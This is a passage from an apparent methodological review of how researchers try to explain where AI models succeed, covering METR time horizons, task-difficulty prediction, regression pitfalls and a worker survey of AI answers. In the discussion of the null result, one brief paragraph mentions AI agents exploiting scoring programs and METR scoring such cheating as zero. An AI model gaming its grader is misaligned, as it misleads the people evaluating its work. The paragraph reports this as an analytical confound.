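Counting task features requires no raters. Al-Haque and Johnson used a program to count features such as the separate edits in each correct solution and the files in each project, so anyone who repeats the work will get the same numbers. Their meaning is still open to argument, because many separate edits could indicate a job that divides neatly into short steps or one where the agent has to hunt through scattered files.

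An outside proxy for one predictor can also partly measure another. The number of public code repositories in a programming language is a natural proxy for data abundance, and people's opinions of AI don't affect it. But it can differ from the amount of code used in training, because AI companies discard some public code and buy private code. Popular languages also attract commercial attention, so the count partly measures how much AI companies targeted the language. The count should at least date from before the model's training, because a later one may include AI-written code.

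### Errors that shift credit

Random error in a single predictor usually makes its effect look too small. With two correlated predictors, error in one also distorts the estimated effect of the other, which then includes part of the first predictor's effect.

Suppose verifiability raises success by 20 points per standard deviation, data abundance has no effect, and the two correlate at ρ = 0.8. The researcher measures data abundance perfectly, but only a share λ of the variance in the verifiability ratings is real and the rest is noise. In a large sample, the regression gives:

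slope on verifiability = 20 × λ(1 − ρ²) / (1 − λρ²)

slope on data abundance = 20 × ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

If λ is 0.6, the slopes are 7.0 for verifiability and 10.4 for data abundance, so data abundance appears to have the stronger effect even though it has none. This happens because data abundance acts as a second measurement of verifiability. When two tasks have the same noisy verifiability rating, the one with more data is probably easier to check, and the regression uses that information.

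Adding raters would help correct these slopes, but adding tasks would not. Averaging four raters with independent errors raises λ to 0.86, and the slopes become 13.7 and 5.1. Asking one language model to rate each task four times is a poor substitute, because the same errors are likely to recur across its ratings.

Repository counts are exact and verifiability ratings are not, so an analysis can credit the counts with some of verifiability's effect. Errors in human completion times can likewise shift credit to any feature that is more common in long tasks. METR estimated how such errors affect its horizons by adding more noise to the human times, refitting its curves and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

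### Verifiability depends on the model

Verifiability at run time depends on the model as well as the task, since a system without tests or an answer key has to judge its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 language models on nine benchmarks, both as solvers and as judges of proposed solutions. Across the benchmarks, accuracy at solving and accuracy at judging correlated strongly. All nine benchmarks have an answer key or fixed rules, so a developer could check answers to any of them during training. The differences in judging accuracy come from the models and the subject matter.

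A researcher who scores verifiability by how well current models judge answers is measuring success a second time, so the two will correlate strongly. A better measure is how much easier judging is than solving. Lu and colleagues found the highest ratios of judging accuracy to solving accuracy in sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. The ratios were lower where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, as in factual recall.

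Verifiability can also change over time while the task stays the same. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. In it, two programs argue over which digit an image shows by revealing a few pixels to a third program, the judge. The researcher scored each attempt against 14 requirements for a correct reproduction. The number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward, although almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

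The researcher argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because there would have been almost nothing for a check to rank. That seems right for a pass-or-fail check. It is less clear for the list of 14 requirements, which showed progress from one model to the next, though training needs differences among attempts by the same model. The test covered only one task with three attempts per model, too few to show how common the pattern is. But it does show that raters should state which model and which check they had in mind when rating verifiability, especially in a study that pools several generations of models.

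## Regressions within software tasks

In a study confined to software, each extra task adds information about the predictors, because tasks in the same benchmark can differ in how easily an agent can test its work, how closely they resemble the model's training data and how neatly they divide into steps. This avoids one weakness of comparing domains. But software tasks differ much less from one another than from tasks in law or fiction. Nearly all software benchmark tasks also have an automatic grader, so developers could have trained models on tasks like any of them.

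### METR's messiness score

METR's 2025 paper on time horizons contains an early regression of this kind. It uses HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks on which skilled humans have been timed, and RE-Bench, a small set of research-engineering tasks. METR rated these tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features that are common in real work and might make a task harder for AI. They include the lack of any provided way to verify the work, mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes during the task and a need to seek out missing information. A task's score is the number of factors present. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8.

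METR then compared the messiness scores with residuals, the differences between AI agents' success rates and the rates predicted from task length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower, and the score accounted for 25% of the variation in the residuals. For two tasks of equal length with scores of 1 and 5, success rates would differ by about 32 percentage points.

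This effect is large, but the total weights all 16 factors equally, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from missing checks. A task that lacks a check may well also be novel and hard to restart, and the regression would give the same slope if only novelty mattered.

METR also compared progress on less messy and messier tasks. Agents did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate on both. If training on automatically checked problems drove progress and messiness made that training less useful, we would expect the performance gap to widen. The gap did not visibly widen, but this is weak evidence against verifiability because even the messiest tasks were tidy compared with ordinary work. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 for messiness.

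### Testing 25 factors separately

In 2026 a researcher looked for the individual features that make METR's tasks unusually easy or hard for AI. In this analysis, described earlier, GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and rated the task on about 25 factors. The researcher used HCAST and RE-Bench and left out METR's shortest tasks, which recent models nearly always solve. The outcome variable was each task's residual, averaged over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

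Besides cheap checking and closeness to training data, GPT-5.4 judged whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. Three factors measured how well the task divides:

- whether the longest subtask would take an expert less than 5% of the time needed for the whole task;
- whether a team could finish in less than 10% of the time that one expert needs;
- whether experts could take turns, each working for a tenth of the total time, without losing much to handovers.

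Some factors combined others. One, a version of Greenblatt's description of the tasks that suit AI best, required that a task have a good approximate score and not need novel ideas.

The researcher tried out the factors, the instructions to GPT-5.4 and the measures of association on a small subset of tasks. Before running the full analysis, the researcher pre-registered three factors as the most promising and a wider set as worth testing. This makes it harder to search through the results for a factor that happens to look good.

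Each factor then got three scores, all arranged so that a positive value means AI does better when the factor is present:

1. Correlation is the ordinary correlation between the yes-or-no rating and the residual.
2. Mean difference is the average residual of tasks with the factor minus the average residual of tasks without it.
3. Sign discrimination leaves out tasks with residuals near zero and measures how well the factor predicts whether AI did better or worse than expected on the rest.

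The scores can differ because they respond to different things. If p is the share of tasks with the factor, the first two are related by:

correlation = mean difference × √(p(1 − p)) / standard deviation of the residuals

Suppose a factor raises success by 8 points and the residuals have a standard deviation of 30 points. The correlation is 0.13 if half the tasks have the factor, but only 0.08 if a tenth of them do. Sign discrimination ignores the size of the residuals, so a few extreme tasks can't dominate it.

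Almost all the results were null. The three most promising factors had small effects with wide uncertainty, and one effect was in the opposite direction from expected. In the wider set, only one factor, whether the agent could solve the task using known approaches, was significant in the expected direction after correction. It was barely significant, and only on one of the three scores.

### Correcting for many tests

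The correction was necessary because testing many factors produces false findings. If 25 factors had no effect and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance of at least one false finding would be 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of 25 factors would have to be significant at the 0.2% level instead of the 5% level. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

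The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose the analysis covered 150 tasks, half with a given factor, and the residuals again had a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the mean difference would be 4.9 points. In a test for a positive effect only, like the researcher's, the observed difference would have to exceed about 8 points without the correction and 14 with it. A real effect of 8 points would therefore usually fail the corrected test, although many people would consider it important.

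The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary for overlapping factors like these, because it treats every test as a new chance for error. The researcher notes this but adds that few factors were significant even without the correction, and that some of those pointed in the unexpected direction. The correction is therefore not the main reason for the null result.

### Reasons for the null result

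The researcher still believes that AI is much better at some of METR's tasks than their length suggests, and mainly blames the dataset and method for the lack of a clear pattern. The researcher suggests that the definitions used for the ratings may have been too vague, and that yes-or-no answers don't capture differences of degree. GPT-5.4 saw only what an agent attempting the task would see, so it had no reference solution to help it judge how much novel thinking a task required. The researcher spot-checked some ratings and found them reasonable, but did not always understand the tasks well enough to be confident.

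The residuals used as the outcome may also be inaccurate, because human completion times are uncertain and the curve that converts them into expected success may have the wrong shape. Some tasks also rely on websites that have changed since humans were timed on them. Adjusting the residuals for how chance variation differs across success rates made no meaningful difference.

METR also scores cheating as zero, even on a task the model might have been able to solve honestly. This could hide an effect of verifiability in particular. An agent that can see its exact score may have more opportunity to exploit the scoring program, so easy checking could produce both more honest successes and more disqualified attempts.

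Several factors may matter at once and correlate with one another in complicated ways. The researcher's best guess is that closeness to training data matters, and that the ability to improve a solution in small steps also matters unless the task is too routine to need it. This guess is based on reading transcripts of the agents' work, and the statistical results neither confirm it nor rule it out.

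The null result can be consistent with METR's 8.1 points because METR summed 16 ratings. Errors in individual ratings partly cancel in a sum, and many small effects can add up to a detectable one. The 2026 analysis also used newer models, for which different features may matter.

### Verifiability after the null result

Even a precise null result from these tasks would not refute the claim that verifiability explains AI's strength in software. METR's tasks all have automatic grading, so they barely differ in whether a developer could use a training-time check, and a regression can't estimate the effect of a feature that every task shares.

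Using residuals makes this limit stricter. Suppose training on automatically graded problems had greatly raised success on every task in the collection. METR would have fitted a longer time horizon, and the residuals would still have averaged about zero. The residuals measure only the differences that remain among these tasks, so an advantage common to all of them is counted in the horizon instead.

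The tasks do vary in whether the agent can check its own work while doing them. The analysis gives some evidence against these run-time checks having a very large effect beyond any help they give human workers, at least as GPT-5.4 rated them. A moderate effect is still possible because the uncertainty ranges are wide and rating errors shrink the estimates.

The method tested one factor at a time, so it could not have separated the explanations even if the estimated effects had been strong. A positive result for ease of checking, for example, might have come from closeness to training data. A single regression on all the factors would have adjusted for their overlap, but with imperfect ratings and a limited number of tasks, the estimated slope for each factor would probably have been very uncertain.

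### Ratings that predict difficulty

Public leaderboards record how well many agents did on the same tasks, so combining them gives a much larger set of results. Ge and colleagues used such records for four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, GSO and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty with item response theory (IRT) and tried to predict it from 15 ratings by language models.

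The "verification difficulty" rating runs from 1, for an obvious pass or fail, to 5, for solutions whose correctness depends on rare cases, precise timing or faults that are hard to reproduce. Other ratings cover specialised knowledge, logical reasoning, solution complexity, how unusual the task is, and how hard it would be to find the cause of the fault.

The method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights on the features to minimise:

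Σ(difficulty − predicted difficulty)² + λ × Σ(weight²)

Ordinary regression minimises only the first sum. The second sum penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the weights more stable when features overlap, which usually improves predictions for new tasks. Ge and colleagues chose λ by testing how well different values predicted tasks they had held back.

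The study reports no weights for individual features, including ease of verification. Such a weight would also be hard to interpret. A task with subtle correctness issues is rated hard to verify, but the subtlety also makes it harder to solve. In addition, the raters normally saw the hidden tests, so their ratings don't show how easily an agent could check its work without those tests.

An experiment that varied how much information the raters had is a partial substitute. Ge and colleagues started with ratings based only on the problem statement, then gave the raters more material in stages, keeping the 15 most useful features each time. They again measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure.

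| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| + software project | 0.798 | 0.727 |
| + tests | 0.834 | 0.725 |
| + reference solution | 0.848 | 0.797 |

Adding the tests helped considerably on SWE-bench Verified and not at all on GSO. The first result may reflect an effect of the tests on difficulty, since a thorough set of hidden tests can make a task harder by catching more mistakes. The tests may also simply show what the solution has to do, which would help a rater judge the difficulty without affecting it. Ge and colleagues say they can't distinguish these possibilities, though they suspect that the tests do create some of the difficulty.

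### A constant guess with a good score

The prediction behind the AUC of 0.848 uses the agent's ability as well as the task's difficulty, and ability alone can produce a good score (random guessing scores 0.5). *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, where a rollout is one run of an agent on a task. If every task has the same estimated difficulty, difficulty cancels out, and AUC becomes the probability that the agent behind a random success is more able than the agent behind a random failure, with ties counting as half.

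Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of tasks and a weak one solves 20%, and both attempt every task. The strong agent then accounts for 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. If we draw one success and one failure at random, the success comes from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one 64% of the time. Both come from the same agent 32% of the time, which counts as a tie. Predicting success from the agent's identity alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, without using any information about the tasks.

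Krsteski and Meyer tested the same idea on real results from 497 agents attempting 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. They compared four ways of assigning difficulty, and also counted how often each put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order:

| Estimated difficulty | AUC | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the agents' actual results | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average for the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
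| Same value for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Fitted values shuffled among tasks | 0.610 | 50% |

The averages and the constant get 0% because tied tasks count as wrong. Shuffling produces a lower AUC than the constant because false differences between tasks partly obscure the real differences between agents. The benchmark averages have the highest AUC of the three uninformative methods, but they don't distinguish a benchmark's easiest task from its hardest. An AUC is therefore little evidence of whether verifiability matters within a benchmark without the AUC of a constant guess for comparison.

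Ge and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that uses only each agent's average success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the baseline scored about 0.72, and adding the 15 ratings raised the score by 0.12. An estimate that used the results of every task scored about 0.945, so the ratings provided slightly more than half of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Pro and GSO, they provided about a third. The features contain information about difficulty, but much less than the difference between the method's score and 0.5 suggests.

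### Predictions on unfamiliar benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer used rank correlation as their main measure, which compares the predicted order of tasks with their actual order. It equals 1 if the orders match and about 0 if the prediction is useless. They also rescaled difficulty within each benchmark so that a method could not score well just by predicting which benchmarks are hard.

The features included the length of the task description, details of its structure and a numerical summary of its meaning. The strongest single group was based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word fragment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a chain of reasoning about each task, and smaller models measured the entropy along it. The idea is that harder or less familiar tasks lead to less predictable reasoning.

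When other tasks from the same benchmark were available for fitting, description length alone gave a rank correlation of 0.086, entropy gave 0.193, and all the features together gave 0.399. When the whole benchmark was new, all the features together gave only 0.225. Squaring the two correlations for the full set shows that its predictions account for about 16% of the variation in ranks on familiar benchmarks and 5% on new ones.

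The fall matters for the question of causes because a feature that makes tasks easier in one benchmark will often do so in another, while there is no reason to expect a pattern that merely reflects how one benchmark's builders write their tasks to carry over. In a separate comparison of statistical methods, a random forest, which can fit complicated patterns, had the highest rank correlation on familiar benchmarks (0.475) but the lowest on new ones (0.130), because more of what it had learned was true only of particular benchmarks. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.451 on familiar benchmarks and 0.295 on new ones.

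None of the features Krsteski and Meyer describe directly measures ease of checking. Entropy may partly reflect familiarity, and therefore data abundance, but reasoning could also be less predictable because a problem is long or intricate. Rescaling within benchmarks made sense for helping designers choose among candidate tasks without paying to run agents on them. But it also removes average differences between fields, such as a general advantage in coding over office work, and these make up much of the variation that the four explanations are supposed to account for.

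Even a large residual in such a model can have several causes. In SWE-bench Verified, agents solved one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, 9% of the time and another 72% of the time. OpenAI had found that the first task's description lacked information, and had found signs that models had seen the second in training. Krsteski and Meyer point out that the first was harder than their model predicted and the second easier, as one would expect. But their model predicted the same difficulty for both tasks, so its features had not distinguished them. The residuals are consistent with OpenAI's audit, but could not have revealed the causes without it.

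### Two groups of features, one pattern

Al-Haque and Johnson avoided the problem with AUC by studying a single agent. Its ability is the same in every attempt, so predicting from ability alone gives a constant guess, which scores 0.5. They divided their features into three groups: patch features describe the correct code change, repository features describe the software project, and prompt features describe the wording of the problem. They removed 9 overlapping features and kept 54, all with a variance inflation factor below 8.

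They fitted their models to 80% of the 45,769 tasks and tested them on the rest. The main method was XGBoost, which combines hundreds of small decision trees and can find patterns that linear regression misses. They repeated the analysis with different groups of features. In these results, AUC measures how well the model predicts whether the agent solved a task at least once, and the last column shows how much of the variation in success rates the model explains:

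| Features | AUC | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 0.846 | 37.5% |
| Repository only | 0.839 | 35.0% |
| Prompt only | 0.599 | 2.5% |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 | 40.1% |
| All 54 | 0.863 | 40.6% |

Repository features explain 35% of the variation if they enter the model first, but add only 2.6 percentage points if patch features are already in it. Neither number measures the importance of the repository. Together the two groups explain 40.1% of the variation. Only patch features can explain 5.1 points of this, only repository features can explain 2.6, and either group could explain the remaining 32.4. About four-fifths of the explained variation therefore can't be assigned to one group on statistical grounds alone.

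The feature groups overlap even though all the individual variance inflation factors were acceptable. Those factors are based on weighted sums of features, but XGBoost can use more complicated combinations. Two groups can also contain much the same information even if no single feature closely duplicates another.

The overlap may come partly from how Al-Haque and Johnson divided the data. They assigned tasks to the two parts individually, and there were about 29 tasks for each of the 1,553 projects, so most projects would have tasks in both. Features such as the number of files and the size of the code could then nearly identify a project, allowing the model to base its predictions on how often the agent succeeded there. The effects of anything peculiar to the project, including how often its code appeared in the agent's training data, would then be attributed to the repository features.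 Testing the model on new projects would show how much of the 35% comes from identifying projects in this way.

Al-Haque and Johnson ranked individual features using SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that went into it. The top three were the number of lines deleted in the correct solution, the number of separate edits and the average distance between edits in the same file. Together they received 29% of the total credit, and larger values of these features generally lowered the predicted chance of success.

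Prompt features received little credit overall, but they were among the five largest contributors for 70.3% of tasks with middling predicted success, compared with 26.8% of the easiest tasks and 6.8% of the hardest. Clear wording may matter more for tasks of middling difficulty. But part of the pattern comes from grouping tasks by predicted success. A task falls in the middle group only if its large contributions are absent or cancel out, so small contributions are more likely to reach the top five.

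The dataset can't show whether training-time checks matter, because every task in it has tests. A few features concern the project's own tests, such as the number of test files, but they don't show whether those tests cover the fault the agent has to fix. The strongest features describe the size and spread of the solution, which are ambiguous signs of how decomposable a task is.

### Predictive weight and causal effect

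SHAP values and regression weights describe how a model makes its predictions. They equal causal effects only under strong assumptions, and a model can predict very well while relying on the wrong feature. A small example with ridge regression shows how this happens.

Suppose a task's difficulty rises by 1 unit for each standard deviation of novelty and doesn't depend on verification difficulty, but the two features correlate at 0.9. If λ is a tenth of the number of tasks, ridge regression on a large sample gives novelty a weight of 0.725 and verification difficulty a weight of 0.225. The penalty causes this split, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

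The prediction still captures 98.5% of the variation in difficulty that novelty causes, because verification difficulty is strongly correlated with novelty. With λ at half the number of tasks, the weights are 0.48 for novelty and 0.31 for verification difficulty, and the prediction captures 92%. A reader who took these weights as effects would conclude that making solutions easier to verify is about two-thirds as useful as making tasks less novel, when it would not make the tasks any easier.

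Ordinary regression, which has no penalty, would give the right weights on average in this example, but they would be imprecise in a small sample and wrong if the ratings of novelty contained errors. Dropping one feature and checking whether accuracy falls would also mislead. Removing novelty would reduce accuracy only modestly because verification difficulty could substitute for it, so the real cause would look less important than it is.

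Prediction is enough for some purposes. A benchmark designer can choose a mix of easy and hard tasks knowing only that long, scattered code changes predict failure. But a company deciding whether to spend money on better tests needs to know what causes the failures.

### Tracking several features at once

Given these problems, it may be better to track AI progress across several task features than to search for the single best predictor. Researchers would label each task separately for checks available in training, checks available during the work, familiarity, novelty and divisibility. They would then report success for combinations of these features, such as familiar tasks without a check during the work and unfamiliar tasks with one. Tracking the same combinations over several generations of models would show whether progress is spreading across them or remains concentrated in a few.

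For the structural features they measured, Al-Haque and Johnson similarly recommend describing the mix of tasks in each benchmark and reporting success separately for each band of difficulty. An improvement that comes entirely from easy tasks would then look different from one on large, scattered changes, even if the average score rose by the same amount. They also expect different tasks to be hard for different agents, so each agent might need its own profile.

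A portfolio needs many more tasks than a single average does. Four yes-or-no features produce 16 combinations, so 150 tasks would give about 9 per combination even if they were spread evenly. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the average for each combination would have a standard error of about 10 points. Existing tasks are not spread evenly, because the features are correlated, and some of the most informative combinations may have no tasks.

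Researchers can build tasks to fill those gaps. Ge and colleagues propose creating versions of a task that differ in only one respect, such as how thorough its tests are. If the agent succeeds more often on one version, the subject, software project and solution length can't explain the difference, because both versions share them.

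## Comparisons across occupations and subject areas

The predictors vary far more in studies that go beyond software. But most office work has no automatic tests or records of how long it takes, so researchers have to rely on workers' opinions, rough time estimates and ratings by language models.

### Workers' ratings of 6,648 tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed workers from nearly every group of occupations in the United States for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept the 62.6% of tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They used GPT-5 to turn these tasks into self-contained written scenarios of about 150 words. Five models from a pool of 41 then answered each scenario in up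 to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

By July 2026 the team had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks, and the acceptance rate was 60%. It fell only slowly as tasks got longer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

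Here p is the chance that a worker accepts an answer, and the left side is the log-odds of acceptance. The minutes are the worker's estimate of how long a person would need. For a task ten times as long, the log-odds are 0.27 lower, so an acceptance rate of 60% would fall to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's software and research tasks, the slope was −1.08. With that slope, a tenfold increase in length would reduce a 60% rate to 34%.

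Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for METR's steeper slope. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope (−0.99). Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Fitting each model separately didn't produce slopes as steep as METR's either. They think the kind of task may matter more, because METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, while workplace tasks often have many acceptable answers.

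The slope may also reflect decomposability, but it can't measure it separately from variation in model performance. Mertens and colleagues show how the slope and decomposability could be related. Suppose a task of length T requires N₀ × T^γ dependent steps without a fatal mistake, and the number of steps a model completes before such a mistake varies randomly, with spread σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the curve is then −γ/σ. Because the regression estimates only this ratio, a flat curve could mean either that longer tasks contain few extra dependent steps or that the length of the models' error-free runs varies widely.

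Slopes also differ among job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations. They range from −0.39 in personal care to about zero in several others, including legal work. But the legal estimate has a standard error of 0.20, so legal work could plausibly have a slope as steep as computing's −0.29. The survey format is also a problem because it reduces a project that takes a person a week to a single reply of at most 700 words, so the model may never have to carry out the long chain of steps that makes the project hard.

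### Computing below the average

Acceptance rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. Computer and mathematical occupations tied for fourth-lowest among 22 job families, at 55.6%. If coding is one of AI's strongest areas, these occupations would be expected to rank near the top.

Task length explains some of the 13-percentage-point gap between computing tasks and installation and repair tasks. Computing tasks took an average of 20.2 hours, compared with 5.1 hours for installation and repair. With a slope of −0.27, this fourfold difference accounts for about 4 of the 13 points.

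The screening also affects the two fields differently. In repair work it removes the physical tasks and leaves written ones, such as explaining a maintenance schedule, while in computing it probably keeps most of the job, including the hard parts. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) shows how uneven such a screen can be. Its stricter test is whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and on a scale from 0 to 1, construction scores 0.07 and computing 0.74. The 69% acceptance rate therefore describes a small and unusual part of repair work.

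The standard for success also differs. Time horizons are based on how long a skilled person needs, whereas acceptance rates depend on what a manager in the occupation expects. GPT-5 matched each scenario's difficulty to an experienced worker in that occupation, so an answer that satisfies a programmer may be a greater achievement than one that satisfies a worker in a field with less specialised training.

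Workers may also miss faults more often in some fields than in others. Suppose half the AI's answers in each of two fields are good, and workers accept all of those. If workers catch 90% of the bad answers in one field and 60% in the other, they will accept 55% of all answers in the first and 70% in the second. The AI is equally good in these two fields, yet the 15-point gap is about as large as the one between computing and repair. Acceptance rates can therefore overstate how well AI does work that is hard to check.

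The models in the survey also could not open files, run programs or read error messages, so they lacked run-time checks, one of the main advantages that coding systems have in practice. Any benefit from abundant data or developer targeting should remain, because training had already changed the models' weights. Computing's low rank is therefore evidence that its usual lead depends heavily on run-time checks, but this evidence is weak because computing tasks may simply be harder and computing jobs include much besides writing code. The models date from June 2023 to August 2025, so the ranking is of little use for judging current coding agents.

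### Time horizons in nine benchmarks

METR's 2025 comparison of subject areas uses benchmark scores instead of workers' opinions. METR ran almost no new experiments and chose nine existing benchmarks that had public results and some way of estimating how long each task takes a person. The estimates vary greatly in quality. For a set of mathematics problems, one researcher timed himself on 28 questions. For competitive programming, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.

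METR then fitted its usual curve, with an adjustment for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed a β of roughly 0.6, the average from its software tasks, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for screen control was much shorter but was growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was the main exception, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR measured the software's horizon by how far the cars travelled before the driver had to take over, using data from owners' surveys and tracking apps.

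A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR treats this link as too weak if β, which measures its strength, is below 0.25 for most models. Video questions failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small decline for such a large difference. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take many more steps to answer. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, because people can skip through a recording.

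The link also weakened on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as models approached the top score. A job's price is no better as a substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 model did not do significantly worse on higher-paying jobs.

The MIT survey would fail METR's test as well. Its slope of −0.27 per tenfold increase equals a β of only 0.08 per doubling, and even the steepest job family reaches 0.12. METR's software data have a β of 0.33 when pooled across models in the same way. Residual difficulty is therefore a poor outcome measure for much written office work, because human time predicts too little of AI's success for the residual to mean much.

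### Level and growth

AI can be much weaker in one domain than in another and still improve just as fast, so the causes of its current performance may differ from the causes of its improvement. If horizons double every four months in both domains, a domain with a horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings, or almost two years, behind, and the lag stays the same as long as both keep growing at that rate.

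A lasting handicap could produce such a gap. In OSWorld, a screen-control benchmark, more than 75% of 550 failed attempts involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor clicking could keep screen-control performance low while larger models and better training methods improved every domain at a similar rate. A late start would produce the same pattern. If companies began targeting screen control two years after coding and then made equally fast progress, targeting would explain the difference in level but not the shared growth rate.

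The gap in horizon length probably isn't due to a lack of training-time checks. METR notes that running and scoring a benchmark usually costs little, so developers can readily use reinforcement learning to raise their models' results on it. This is true of both screen control and mathematics, so easy checking is evidently not enough to produce a long horizon. The similar growth rates don't count against verifiability, though, because if training-time checks drive growth, domains that all have them should grow at similar rates. Self-driving is the only domain in the comparison without a benchmark, and its horizon grew most slowly, but it also differs from the others in developer, technology and the consequences of a mistake.

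The MIT survey is more informative about growth because its tasks probably vary more in how easily a program could check them. Newer frontier models, the best available at release, improved on older ones by similar amounts in most job families. This suggests that causes common to many fields drove much of the improvement. Training on checkable problems could still be one of those causes, if it also improved other kinds of work.

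Growth in horizons is hard to compare across domains whose curves have different slopes. If δ is the yearly rise in the log-odds of success and b is the fall per tenfold increase in length, then:

doubling time in years = b × log₁₀(2) / δ

In the MIT survey, the length of task that frontier models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. With b at 0.27, this implies a δ of about 0.36, or roughly 9 percentage points a year for a task with a 60% success rate. If the slope were as steep as in METR's software data, the same yearly improvement would mean a doubling time of 11 months. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to report changes in the success rate.

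METR's assumed slopes create similar uncertainty. If a system succeeds at 20% of one-hour tasks, a β of 0.6 gives a horizon of 12 minutes, while a β of 0.3 gives 2.4 minutes. Halving β also doubles the apparent growth rate. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so the estimates for screen control could be wrong in both level and growth.

### Eighteen demands

Another approach is to describe what each task requires and see which requirements predict failure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 demands, each from 0 to 5 or above. The demands include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds and several kinds of knowledge. "Volume" reflects how long a competent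 person would need, and "atypicality" reflects how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks. A nineteenth rating, "unguessability", is high for open-ended questions and lower for multiple-choice ones.

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from these ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUC. Since each random forest covers only one model, a constant guess scores 0.5.

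Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, also tested smaller sets of ratings. These are the average AUCs, giving more weight to stronger models:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most important | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
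| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings still work fairly well on new benchmarks, so they capture more than the habits of particular question writers. Atypicality, volume and unguessability raise the AUC from 0.5 to 0.74 on their own, but removing them from the full set lowers it by only about 0.01 because the other ratings contain most of the same information.

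To rank the ratings, Zhou and colleagues shuffled each rating's values among the questions and measured how much the predictions worsened. The most important rating was the need to recognise the limits of one's own knowledge, followed by unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences (such as mathematics), abstraction, logical reasoning and the ability to identify relevant information. The order varied between models, and unguessability came first for Meta's LLaMA models.

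Atypicality, the rating closest to data abundance, ranked tenth out of 19, but this does not show that training data matters little. The atypicality ratings are GPT-4o's guesses about how common each question was, and the ranking method understates a feature's importance when other features can substitute for it. The knowledge ratings may also reflect data abundance, since a model probably learns a common fact more easily than a rare one.

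The demands describe what a task requires of the solver, not how the solver learned to do it or how anyone checks the result. A model's skill at formal reasoning could come from abundant mathematical text, training with automatic checks, or a company's decision to spend money on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that ability on knowledge demands depended mostly on model size, while models that reason at length had an advantage on quantitative and logical demands. This suggests that different parts of training matter for different abilities, but the models also differ in other ways.

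The three approaches leave different gaps:

| Approach | What varies | What stays nearly the same | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | Occupation, task length, model | Text-only scenarios, one short reply, human rating scale | Task difficulty, screening and workers' ability to spot faults |
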